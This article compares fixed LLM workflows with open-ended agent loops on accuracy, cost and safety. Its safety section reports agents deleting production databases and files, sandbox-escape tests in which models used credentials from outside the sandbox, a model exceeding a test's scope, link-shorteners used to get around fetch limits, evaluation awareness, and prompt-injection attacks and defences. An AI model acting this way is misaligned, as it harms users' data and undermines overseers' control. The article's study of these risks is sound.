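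A workflow therefore also needs tests of complete runs, with the same sample sizes as an agent. Those tests should include recent customer messages, because the developer's own examples will mostly be cases the workflow was built for. Agents have this problem too, and Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they don't match real use. When a message arrives that nobody foresaw, the workflow may answer it badly but will still send it down one of four paths the developer has tested, whereas the agent may answer it well or may make a payment through an untested sequence of steps.

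## Which performs better on the same task, and do stronger models change the answer?

A shop might accept an agent that is harder to predict and test than a fixed workflow if the agent got more requests right. Finding out whether it does requires testing both designs on the same task with the same model and tools. Kumar, Lei and colleagues did this for 19 tasks, from scheduling meetings to calculating income tax, in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026). They knew of no published comparison like it.

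### Nineteen tasks and one model

The team, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, built three versions of each system, all with the model DeepSeek-V3.1:

- a fixed workflow, written as an ordinary Python function
- a ReAct loop with the same tools, in which the model chose the steps
- a single model call with the same prompt as the loop but no tools

Many of the tools were what the team calls pseudo-tools. The program runs a pseudo-tool like any other function, but the pseudo-tool sends part of the problem to another model call. That call receives only the text it needs, so irrelevant text from earlier steps can't affect its output.

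The table gives the accuracy for some of the tasks, with the cost of 100 cases in brackets.

| Task | Workflow | ReAct loop | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company accounts (FinQA) | 75% ($0.12) | 32% ($0.95) | 62% ($0.14) |
| Work in a medical records system (MedAgentBench) | 87% ($0.64) | 69% ($0.65) | 0% ($0.22) |
| Income tax | 50% ($1.01) | 15% ($3.49) | 11% ($0.68) |
| Working out a date from clues | 84% ($0.28) | 93% ($0.99) | 52% ($0.10) |
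| Arithmetic with tables | 90% ($0.07) | 97% ($0.69) | 87% ($0.04) |
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 52% ($4.75) | 56% ($7.03) | 11% ($3.50) |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 63% ($0.21) | 72% ($0.54) | 93% ($0.05) |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 64% ($0.70) | 56% ($1.66) | 47% ($0.44) |

The workflow was more accurate than the loop on 12 tasks and less accurate on seven. It was cheaper on all 19, though only by one cent on the medical records tasks. Some of the results are close to ties. The loop led by two of 54 test cases in retail customer service, and by one of 75 on a set of sports questions.

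The widest gap was on FinQA, where the loop did much worse than a single call with no tools. The model must therefore have been able to answer many of the questions it got wrong in the loop. Kumar and colleagues report that tool calls in the loop often failed because the model wrote them incorrectly. In a workflow, code makes the calls, so there is less for the model to get wrong.

The loop's clearest wins were on short puzzles and arithmetic with tables. But on two of the puzzles, and on a task about basketball's rules for trading players, the single call beat both other designs. Splitting a fairly easy question into steps probably gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

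### What six weeks of engineering contributed

The workflows had an advantage over the loops because they contained more of the researchers' knowledge of each task. Over about six weeks, each researcher built and improved the systems for one to three tasks, testing different tools and prompts on practice data. They put what they learned about a task into its tools and workflow. The loop got the same tools, but its prompt was generated automatically from a short description of the task, so it mostly had to work out how to do the task for itself.

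A developer could also write that knowledge into the loop's instructions, as OpenAI recommends. Kumar and colleagues accept that tuning by hand reduces the loop's errors, but they found it slow and expensive. Some badly planned experiments with the loop cost them hundreds of dollars.

An agent can also outperform a workflow without a better model if its tools suit the task. In a later experiment, a model read the records of earlier runs and wrote new pseudo-tools for the loop. On three tasks based on short stories, such as naming a murderer from alibis and motives, the loop then scored 75%, 69% and 68%, compared with 68%, 58% and 61% for the hand-built workflows. However, the loop cost about 7 to 11 times as much.

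Tuning helped the single call as well. With hand-written prompts, some of which told the model to think first, it averaged 56%, matching the loop at less than a third of the cost, and it beat the workflow on nine of the 19 tasks. Much of the improvement came from instructions that suggested a procedure, so these prompts contained something like a written workflow. A few versions also used a second call to extract the answer. This is good evidence for Anthropic's advice to start with one well-prepared call. But a single call doesn't help with jobs that need real tools, and even with tuned prompts it scored 0% on medical records and 11% on retail customer service.

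The study's other limit is its model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which was no longer new in June 2026. Models have become much better at working in loops. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard (2026), the next version, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 67.6% of software problems in a simple agent loop, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4%. A model that makes fewer mistakes in its tool calls loses less accuracy in a loop. But it would also do better in a workflow, so the study doesn't show how large the accuracy gap is now. The cost gap is more likely to last, because a loop resends its growing context at every step.

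### Agents ahead on broken research code

A study of broken research code found the opposite. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) took five published studies whose code ran correctly and made 130 test cases by putting errors into copies of the code. Some cases had simple faults, such as a wrong file path or a missing package. The hardest were missing part of the analysis itself. A repair counted only if the code ran and reproduced the original results.

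The fixed workflow ran the script, sent it to the model with the error log, and ran the corrected version, up to five times. The fullest version of the prompt also included the published paper and all supporting scripts. The researchers compared this workflow with two coding agents, OpenCode and Claude Code, which could open files, edit them and rerun the analysis as they chose for up to 20 minutes. All three systems used the same model, Qwen3-Coder.

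| Errors in the code | Workflow, fullest prompt | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Intermediate | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Missing parts of the analysis | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

Surprisingly, the agents' lead was largest on the simplest errors. This may be because an agent can look up missing information. If a file path is wrong, for example, the agent can list the folder to find the file's real name, whereas the model in the workflow has only the information in its prompt.

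So the two designs had different tools, unlike in Kumar's study. Some of the agents' lead may come from better access to the files rather than from choosing their own steps. Adding a folder listing to the workflow's prompt would probably fix many of the path errors. But the next repair might depend on a package's version or the column names in a data file, and the developer would have to anticipate each of these.

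Other reasons to treat the exact percentages with caution are that the errors were artificial and came from only five studies. The agents could also have opened the correct results, although the researchers checked the logs and found that no agent had done so before finishing its repair.

The model and the harness mattered about as much as the choice between workflow and agent. Claude Code beat OpenCode by 13 to 15 percentage points with the same model. With a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the workflow repaired 73.5% of the hardest cases, more than OpenCode did with Qwen3-Coder.

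### Software repair since 2024

The two designs have competed longest in software repair, and each has led at some point. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether software repair needed agents at all. Agents at the time could take 30 or 40 turns on one problem. Misleading results easily led to errors, and one wrong step could spoil everything after it.

The researchers built a pipeline, also called Agentless, with three stages:

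1. **Finding the place to edit.** The model reads the problem report and a list of the project's files, and picks the files most likely to need changes. A text search adds a few more. The model then narrows these down to functions and finally to lines.
2. **Writing the repair.** The model writes 40 candidate patches.
3. **Choosing a patch.** Code runs the project's existing tests, along with a new test that the model wrote to reproduce the bug. It then picks the most common patch among those that did best.

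With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite (32%), the most of any open-source system, at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. The open-source agent SWE-agent solved 23% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $1.62 per problem. Eight closed-source products scored higher than Agentless, up to 43%, but one of them was built on an earlier version of Agentless. OpenAI also used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

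However, the pipeline lost some problems at every stage. In 82% of cases, the first step found the files that the project's own developers had changed. After the second step, the right functions or classes were still on the list in only 58% of cases. A bug can sometimes be fixed somewhere else, but once the right place had dropped off the list, no later stage could go back for it, whereas an agent can search again when a test fails.

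Newer models got much better at doing that. SWE-bench, the project behind the benchmark, now compares models using mini-SWE-agent, which it describes as "just a simple ReAct agent loop". The program has about 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, a command line. Vals AI uses it too, and its results on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified show how far models have come in the same loop:

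| Model | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | $1.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | $0.04 |

Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because there is so little room left for improvement.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the 32% for Agentless, which was tested on different problems with a much older model. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) provides a closer comparison. It reached 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified with an Agentless-style pipeline and a model trained for it, the best result for an open-source model at the time. Two months later, mini-SWE-agent scored 70.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models still differ, so we can't say how much of the ten-point gap is due to the design.

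Two of the researchers behind Agentless, Chunqiu Steven Xia and Lingming Zhang, have since built an agent. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from mini-SWE-agent and encourages the model to write its own tools during a repair, such as a search tool that skips irrelevant folders. With Gemini 3 Pro, the share of problems solved rose from 74.2% to 77.4%.

The extra freedom helped only some models. In a test on 50 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 62% to 76%, while the much smaller GPT-5-Nano fell from 44% to 14%. GPT-5-Nano didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Schabert and Peters found a similar split in their experiment with written procedures. Three stronger models lost accuracy when they received one step at a time, while a small model gained slightly.

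Agent loops now lead in software repair, and researchers often use them by default. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark where models build on their own earlier code, ran all nine of its models in agent harnesses. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) used mini-SWE-agent as one of its two baselines. The Agentless pipeline remains useful in training, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a simplified version of it to train and test a model.

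Agentless was still right that the agents of 2024 were needlessly complicated. Even now, a more elaborate harness doesn't guarantee a better score. On Vals AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of problems in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. The two commercial harnesses were faster and cost at most half as much, so a developer might prefer them anyway.

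### Why hand-built structure goes out of date

In several posts in spring 2026, Anthropic argued that a step which made up for an older model's weakness may only add cost once a better model arrives, or may prevent the new model from doing something it could now do well.

Its main example is the context reset that Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed because it tended to finish tasks too early, a behaviour Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Summarising the older messages wasn't enough to stop this, so the harness cleared the whole context and started a fresh agent with notes on the work so far. The resets worked, but made the system slower, more complicated and more expensive. When Anthropic ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight".

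A second example is closer to a fixed workflow. In March, Anthropic described a harness that builds whole applications from a request of a few sentences. One agent plans the application, another writes it, and a third tests it and reports faults. With Opus 4.5, the coding agent worked in "sprints", adding one feature at a time and passing a check after each. With Opus 4.6, an engineer removed the sprints, and the agent worked coherently for more than two hours without them.

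The engineer kept the other two agents because the application had fewer features without the planner, and the tester still found real faults, such as a record button in a music program that switched on and off without recording anything. An earlier attempt to simplify the harness all at once had failed, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better, and developers with old workflows could do the same.

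In April, Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advised developers to keep asking "what can I stop doing?" For example, when a tool returns a large table and the model needs only one column, many harnesses put the whole table into the context. A model that can run code can filter the table first and read only the part it needs. This kind of filtering raised Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 45.3% to 61.6%.

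The benefit of giving a model more control can depend heavily on the model. Anthropic let several models summarise their own context during BrowseComp. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its budget for this, but with the same setup Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. A developer who tried the idea only with Sonnet 4.5 would reasonably have dropped it, and would have missed the gains it brought with later models.

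If harnesses keep going out of date, a company that runs agents for its customers needs an easy way to replace them. Anthropic designed its Managed Agents service to make this easy. The service has three separate parts: a log of everything that has happened in the session, the harness that runs the loop, and the sandbox where the agent runs code and edits files. The parts communicate through a few fixed commands, so Anthropic can replace one without changing the rest. Similarly, an operating system lets a program use the same command to read a file from a 1970s disk or a modern drive.

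In the first version, all three parts ran in one container, and if that container failed, the session was lost. Now a new harness can read the log and continue from the last event. The sandbox starts only when the agent needs it, which cut the typical wait for a first response by about 60%. Anthropic also moved passwords and access tokens out of reach of the code that the model writes, rather than rely on tokens with narrow permissions, which would have meant making another assumption about what Claude can't do.

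Most of this evidence is about agent harnesses, so it supports the case against fixed workflows only indirectly. The sprint example is the most relevant, but one engineer judged the results on a few applications. The software repair record is stronger evidence, because the same simple loop kept getting better results as the models improved.

Latent Space reported the same pattern in 2025. It wrote that engineers who work closely with the big AI companies had seen a new model make hundreds of hours of work on hand-tuned workflows obsolete overnight. It also cited the OpenAI researcher Hyung Won Chung, who observed that adding structure helps in the short term but tends to hold a system back as models scale up. But it gave AlphaCodium as a counterexample, a January 2024 workflow for programming problems that was still valuable after OpenAI released o1 later that year.

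Anthropic doesn't expect structure to disappear either. It concluded in its March post that the range of useful harnesses "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves. The tester agent was a waste of money on tasks that Opus 4.6 could handle alone, but it still helped on harder ones. In an earlier trial with Opus 4.5, the full harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a playable video game, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls.

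### Will everything become an agent?

Chase argued in April 2025 that stronger models would not change the answer. He expected agent loops to improve and to be enough for some applications, but thought workflows would remain "simpler, cheaper, faster, and better" for others. He expected most applications to combine the two.

Chase's main reason was that a simple loop would probably be enough only if the model had trained on a lot of data resembling the task. Programming is similar enough across companies for the large AI companies to train their models on it, but Airbnb, Klarna and Rakuten each handle customer support in their own way. He doubted that many companies could train a leading model for their own procedures.

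Later results partly support him. Loops have done extremely well at software repair, as he expected. In Kumar's retail tasks, the loop and the workflow were nearly tied, and neither got much more than half of the cases right. However, a company can put its procedures in the model's context instead of training the model on them. The model may still not follow them. The agents in BABA-Bench often broke rules even when they achieved every required outcome.

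Chase also pointed out that some organisations want a predictable system to earn users' trust or satisfy regulators. A bank may have to check every business customer in a prescribed way, even if a model could spot the suspicious ones faster. A shop may want two customers with the same complaint to get the same treatment. These reasons still apply when models improve.

Anthropic's April article makes a similar exception for structure that protects security, controls costs or helps users. For example, it suggests making an agent wait for the user's confirmation before an action that is hard to reverse. This is a good reason to put a check on `pay_refund`, but not to fix the order of every other step.

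Cost is a weak argument for workflows when there are few requests. In Kumar's retail tasks, the loop cost about 7 cents per case and the workflow about 5. A shop with 10,000 requests a year would save roughly $230 by using the workflow, but building it could cost far more than that. Kumar's nine researchers spent six weeks on their 19 tasks, or up to three weeks of one person's work per task. The saving would matter to a company with millions of requests.

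### Which tasks suit which design

The comparisons suggest six things to consider when choosing a design:

| | Favours a fixed workflow | Favours an open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Nearly the same in every case, as in calculating a tax | Different in each case, as in repairing code |
| Information | The developer can supply it beforehand | The model has to look for it |
| Feedback | Mistakes leave no sign | A failed test or error message reveals them |
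| Model | Small, or unfamiliar with this kind of job | Strong, and trained on similar jobs |
| Number of cases | Enough to repay the work of building it | Too few to repay that work |
| Process | Law or policy prescribes the steps | Only the result matters |

A single job can have features from both columns. The refund desk has a written policy and gets many similar requests, which favours a workflow. But answering a message like the one about the late kettle requires information the developer may not have thought to supply.

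A new model can change the answer where the choice depends on the model's abilities, and a cheaper one can change how many cases it takes to justify a workflow. The other considerations depend on the job. A company that chose a workflow because its model kept writing faulty tool calls should repeat the comparison after an upgrade, but a bank that chose one because the law prescribes its checks would still need those checks.

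## Is a fixed workflow safer?

A fixed order of steps limits what a system can do, but it doesn't make the model better at any of those steps. Whether this limit makes the system safer depends on where the harm comes from. The model may make a mistake, follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, or do something its user never asked for. The user may also intend harm.

### Ordinary mistakes

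The refund workflow can only make small payment mistakes. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 messages a year and the sorting call wrongly labels 1% of them as refund requests. The code pays only for recent orders of up to 100 dollars, so these 100 mistakes cost the shop at most 10,000 dollars. The refund agent might make fewer mistakes, but one of them could be a 400-dollar refund on a six-month-old order. If `pay_refund` enforces the shop's limits and refuses to pay for the same order twice, the agent can't pay more than 100 dollars per order either.

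Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Fixing the steps mainly reduces the possible damage, and its effect on the number of failures is less clear. Longer runs give errors more chances to compound, but the agent loop was more accurate than the workflow on some of the tasks Kumar and colleagues tested. Those tests measured correct answers and costs but didn't measure damage.

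More powerful tools can do more damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses an assistant that organises a user's files, for example by moving all tax documents into one folder. A model with a full command line could do almost any such job, but it could also accidentally delete many files. A developer could prevent this by limiting the model to a short list of ready-made commands, none of which deletes anything. But then the developer has to anticipate every useful command, and the assistant loses most of its ability to find files from a vague description.

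### Two deleted databases

In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live production database of a startup called PocketOS. The agent was running in the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent was working on a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to delete both the database and the backups, and then apologised (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*).

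In July, Claude Opus 5 destroyed another production database after mistaking it for a test database. Backups restored only part of the data, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

The July job seems to have been a migration, a change to how a database is organised, and a fixed workflow could probably have done it. Developers often script migrations. The script specifies which database it will change, and a gate can stop it from running on the production database unless someone has made a backup. A person would still have to decide what to change.

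The PocketOS case is harder to judge. A script for a routine task would have had no step that searched for keys or deleted databases, and it would have stopped with an error if it met an unexpected obstacle. But people use coding agents largely because they can't list the steps of a programming job in advance. The Agentless pipeline repaired software in fixed stages, and its model never had a command line it could use to look for a key, but agent loops are now better at such repairs. A company that used only pipelines for its programming would have avoided this kind of accident but given up a lot of useful work.

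The design wasn't the only cause in either case. Antipov describes the July incident as a lesson in the consequences of unlimited rights, and a read-only account would have protected the database under either design.

Scripts can destroy data too. In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). The title of SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are folders that link to other folders. A program that empties a junction may empty the folder it links to. A person writing a clean-up script could easily make the same mistake, and the script would repeat it on every computer that ran it.

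Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in the problem. A count of failures also doesn't show how often agents fail, or whether fixed workflows doing the same jobs would have failed less.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text into a document, web page or message, and a model wrongly treats it as an instruction. Open-ended agents are exposed to this because the model chooses each action aₜ based on the history hₜ, which includes the results of earlier tool calls. If the result o₁ is a web page written by an attacker, the attacker's text is part of h₁ and can influence a₁ and every later action.

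The strongest defence is to choose all the steps before the system reads any untrusted text. The sequence a₀, a₁, a₂, … then depends only on h₀, which contains the user's request and the developer's instructions, so any text from an attacker that the system reads later cannot add, remove or reorder a step.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the user's boss. Before opening the calendar, the model could write a short program:

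```
schedule = read_calendar(today)
text     = model("Turn this schedule into a short email.", schedule)
send_email(to = boss, body = text)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program. Someone may have sent the user a calendar invitation with hidden instructions to delete emails or forward them to a stranger. Those instructions might affect the output of the model call in the second line, but that call can only return text. The program has no step that deletes or forwards emails, and it already contains the boss's address.

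Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built CaMeL, a framework based on this principle, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It extracts the control flow (which steps run) and the data flow (which values go from one step to another). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that knowing the data flow could also make human checks more efficient. For example, the software could ask the user to confirm an email only if its text came from a stranger's invitation.

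CaMeL is an example of one of the six defensive patterns in their paper. The table describes five of them, and in the other, a separate model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still change | What the system loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a list of ready-made actions and never reads their results | Which action the model picks, if the text is in the request | Requests the developer didn't think of |
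| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside data | The inputs to those calls, such as the body of an email | The ability to change the plan after seeing a result |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program before it reads outside data | The content that passes through the program | The ability to rewrite the program after seeing a result |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | The answer about that one document | Jobs that don't split into independent pieces |
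| Context minimization | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Which action the system takes | Replies that respond to details in the message |

In all five patterns, the attacker can still influence some of the data. The hidden calendar text can't change who gets the email, but it can change what the email says, and the boss may believe it. Similarly, if the file assistant's plan consists only of finding and moving files, an attacker's text may influence which file it moves and where, so a private document could end up in a public folder. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting what passes between steps to a number, a yes or no, or an item from a fixed list, because none of these has room for an instruction.

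How much usefulness a fixed workflow sacrifices depends on the job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, because its choice of steps should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. An agent that answers questions from a company database loses more, because the model can no longer look at the results and decide whether it needs another search. A coding agent loses the most, because in the safest version they consider, it sees only a strictly formatted list of an outside program's functions, without explanations or examples.

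The refund workflow doesn't follow the principle completely, because the model reads the customer's message before the code chooses a branch. A manipulative message could therefore get the model to label it "refund", but the code would still pay only if the order met the shop's limits. The drafting call is a bigger weakness because it also reads the message, so the customer might get it to promise a larger refund. The developer could prevent this by giving the drafting call only the outcome, though the reply couldn't then address anything else the customer had written.

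A fixed workflow can be as exposed as an agent if one of its steps is dangerous. For example, if a model with access to the company's mail handles a document from a stranger in one step, the order of the other steps wouldn't protect the mail.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reasoned through ten applications but didn't measure attacks on finished systems. They argue that better models and attack detectors will stop more attacks but are unlikely to give general-purpose agents a reliable guarantee against them. A plan that the software won't change guarantees the order of steps even if the attack fools the model every time. Whether that guarantee is worth the lost flexibility depends on how much harm a single successful attack could do.

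### Actions nobody asked for

A model may also do something that neither its user nor an attacker asked for. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests for this. Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness, and puts something that would help with the task, such as a file or a login credential, outside the sandbox. The instructions may stress urgency but never permit the model to leave. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) adds that Siren has 26 kinds of sandbox and over 1,700 scenarios, and that the models ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's products.

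The newest Claude models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found, without good reason to think they were allowed to, in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the older Mythos 5.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These figures probably include all such use, even when the model had some reason to think it was allowed.

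A model confined to one narrow step has fewer chances to do any of this. The sorting call in the refund workflow has no tools, so it can't look for a credential. If the model answered with a request to open a file, the code would treat the request as an invalid label.

An agent also makes many more decisions. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking an unwanted action at each tool call, and the calls were independent, a run of 50 calls would have about a 5% chance of including at least one. In a workflow where code makes every tool call, the model doesn't make these decisions. But this protection depends on keeping each step narrow. A workflow step that gives a model a command line for 20 minutes carries the same risks that Siren tests for.

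Every model in Siren's test worked as an agent, so the fall from 39% to 3.1% is a difference between two models and doesn't measure how much a fixed workflow would have helped. It does suggest that a better-trained model can greatly reduce the risk without any change to the design. 杨 writes that Anthropic isn't sure what caused the improvement, though training models to respect boundaries may have helped.

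Models also reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked access. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each action. With all three measures, unauthorised use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic warns that the test rates don't predict how often models will do this in real use. The rates could be too high because the scenarios are deliberately tempting, or too low if models behave better when they suspect a test. In a separate Anthropic audit of Mythos 5.2, this suspicion appeared to influence one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts. Anthropic has published little about how such suspicion changes the model's behaviour, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

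Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a UK AI Security Institute test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The test, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), required the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

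Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A workflow that fetches pages from a list written in code would have prevented the link-shortening, because the model would never supply the address. But a fixed workflow would be little use in the security institute's test, where the model had to find its own way into the network.

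### Misuse by the user

A malicious user can do little with a narrow workflow. The refund workflow can only sort messages, look up orders, pay small refunds and draft replies, while a general agent with a command line and web access can help with almost anything its model doesn't refuse.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture shop's chatbot whose users may try to make it write something embarrassing. The shop could use a classifier to reject every message that isn't about furniture. Like the router that read the message about the late kettle, the classifier makes one decision about the whole message, so an unrelated request can get through alongside a real question about furniture. Comparing each message with a list of approved requests is stricter, but it also turns away honest customers whose questions nobody foresaw.

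In another example, a customer tries to talk a chatbot into a large discount on a car. The system first turns the customer's message into a database search for current offers. It then removes the message, so the model call that writes the reply receives only the search results, not the customer's attempts at persuasion.

However, a predictable rule is also easier to exploit. A dishonest customer who discovers that the shop automatically refunds every recent order of up to 100 dollars could claim a refund every month, and the workflow would pay each time. The agent can list the customer's past orders and might notice the pattern, like the experienced investigator in OpenAI's payment fraud example. But the customer might also persuade the agent to make an exception. Once the shop knows about the trick, it can limit the number of refunds per customer in either design.

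Fixing the steps gives no protection when the person writing the workflow intends harm. A fraudster could build one that writes and sends scam messages, and would probably benefit from its low and predictable cost. There seems to be no study in which the same people try to misuse both designs, so the claim that workflows are safer against misuse is based on reasoning about what each system can do.

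### The case against full autonomy

The best-known argument against giving models too much control comes from four researchers at Hugging Face. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems in five levels by how much the model controls:

1. The model's output has no effect on which steps run.
2. The model chooses between paths.
3. The model chooses a tool and its inputs.
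4. The model decides what to do next and whether to continue.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

The refund workflow is at level 2 and the refund agent is at level 4. Mitchell and colleagues count only level 5 as fully autonomous, which they define as being able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints".

One paper assessed how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, using statements about agents from research, marketing, surveys and news reports. For some values, such as efficiency, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks. The paper found that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow as people hand over more control.

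Mitchell and colleagues object to level 5 mainly for security reasons. At the first four levels, developers control which code the system can run, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. A system that writes its own code could create a security breach that no developer foresaw, get around a guardrail, or combine individually safe actions into something harmful. Mitchell and colleagues see "no clear benefit" in full autonomy that would justify these risks, and they prefer systems that leave people some control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position.

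Mitchell and colleagues also discuss the case for full autonomy. Some researchers think fully autonomous systems would help us understand human intelligence or make up for human error. Others want to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work) and expect it to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too.

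In its article on containing Claude, Anthropic makes a practical case for giving agents more access. It argues that as agents learn to do the work of a person or even a team, companies give up more by not using them. When the article appeared in May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It reported that its developers were more productive as a result. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits if others accept this argument. But it also sets limits, and in April 2026 it held back Claude Mythos Preview because the potential damage was too great. The disagreement is largely about whether the limit should depend on the type of system or on how well developers can contain it.

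Mitchell and colleagues argue more convincingly against systems that nobody can stop or contain than for fixed workflows. They classify systems by reasoning about their risks and don't measure how often systems at each level cause harm. Their definition of full autonomy is also ambiguous. Claude Code and Codex routinely write and run code, so whether they are fully autonomous depends on whether a sandbox counts as a predefined constraint.

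Their historical example is also better evidence for human supervision than for fixed steps. In 1980, computers running conventional programs, with no model choosing their steps, wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

### Repeated errors, missed exceptions and inattentive supervisors

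Fixed workflows also carry risks, because a workflow with an error in its code repeats that error in every case it affects. In *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026) put one researcher's exact method for analysing laboratory measurements into a fixed tool that a model could call. Four runs of the same analysis gave identical results, while three commercial AI platforms either gave varying results or failed at the task. Scientists want that consistency from a correct method, but if the researcher had described one setting wrongly, all four runs would have given the same wrong answer.

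At the refund desk, the code might refund an item's list price instead of the lower sale price the customer paid. Tests with full-price orders would still pass. If 1,000 customers returned sale items before anyone noticed, and the average overpayment was 20 dollars, the shop would lose 20,000 dollars, twice the most it could lose from the 100 mislabelled messages. The agent would also overpay if it used the same payment tool, although it might detect that the refund was larger than the payment. Once someone finds the error, correcting one line fixes every later case in both designs.

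Agents can also repeat mistakes, since every customer's request goes to the same model. In Mehta's tests, for example, an agent handled some questions nearly the same way each time and usually got them wrong.

A workflow also can't respond to an exception its developer didn't foresee. Suppose a customer asks for a refund because her new kettle caught fire. The model labels the message "refund", the code pays her, and the drafting call writes a polite reply. The refund is correct, but no one at the shop learns that its kettles may be dangerous. The agent could pass the message to staff, as a person almost certainly would. The developer can add a "safety problem" label, but only after thinking of the possibility.

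An agent may miss the exception too. In the experiment with deliberately broken tools, agents often overlooked plausible wrong values and sometimes reported problems where there were none. Staff may start to ignore an agent that raises too many false alarms.

A system that nearly always works can also make its supervisors careless. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests, and paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may have been fine. Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to trust a system's mistakes if it is usually right.

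This could be a bigger problem for workflows, because staff who have watched the same four paths work for months have little reason to keep checking them. But a workflow also interrupts staff less often, so they may pay more attention to its few handovers than to an agent's frequent questions. Anthropic's figures come from an agent, and nobody seems to have measured whether people supervise one design more carefully than the other. The shop could test its own staff by adding a few deliberately wrong cases to the ones they review and counting how many they catch.

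## How can one system combine fixed and open-ended parts?

A shop can combine fixed and open-ended parts in one refund desk. Code can control the payments while a model investigates the awkward messages, or a model can run the conversation and leave the payments to code. A model can also write a workflow for a single job, or software can turn an agent's successful runs into a workflow for later runs. These four combinations differ mainly in what decides the order of the steps, and when.

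### A fixed workflow with one open-ended step

The refund workflow handles the message about the late kettle badly because no label fits it. The developer could add a label, "unclear", that starts a small agent:

```
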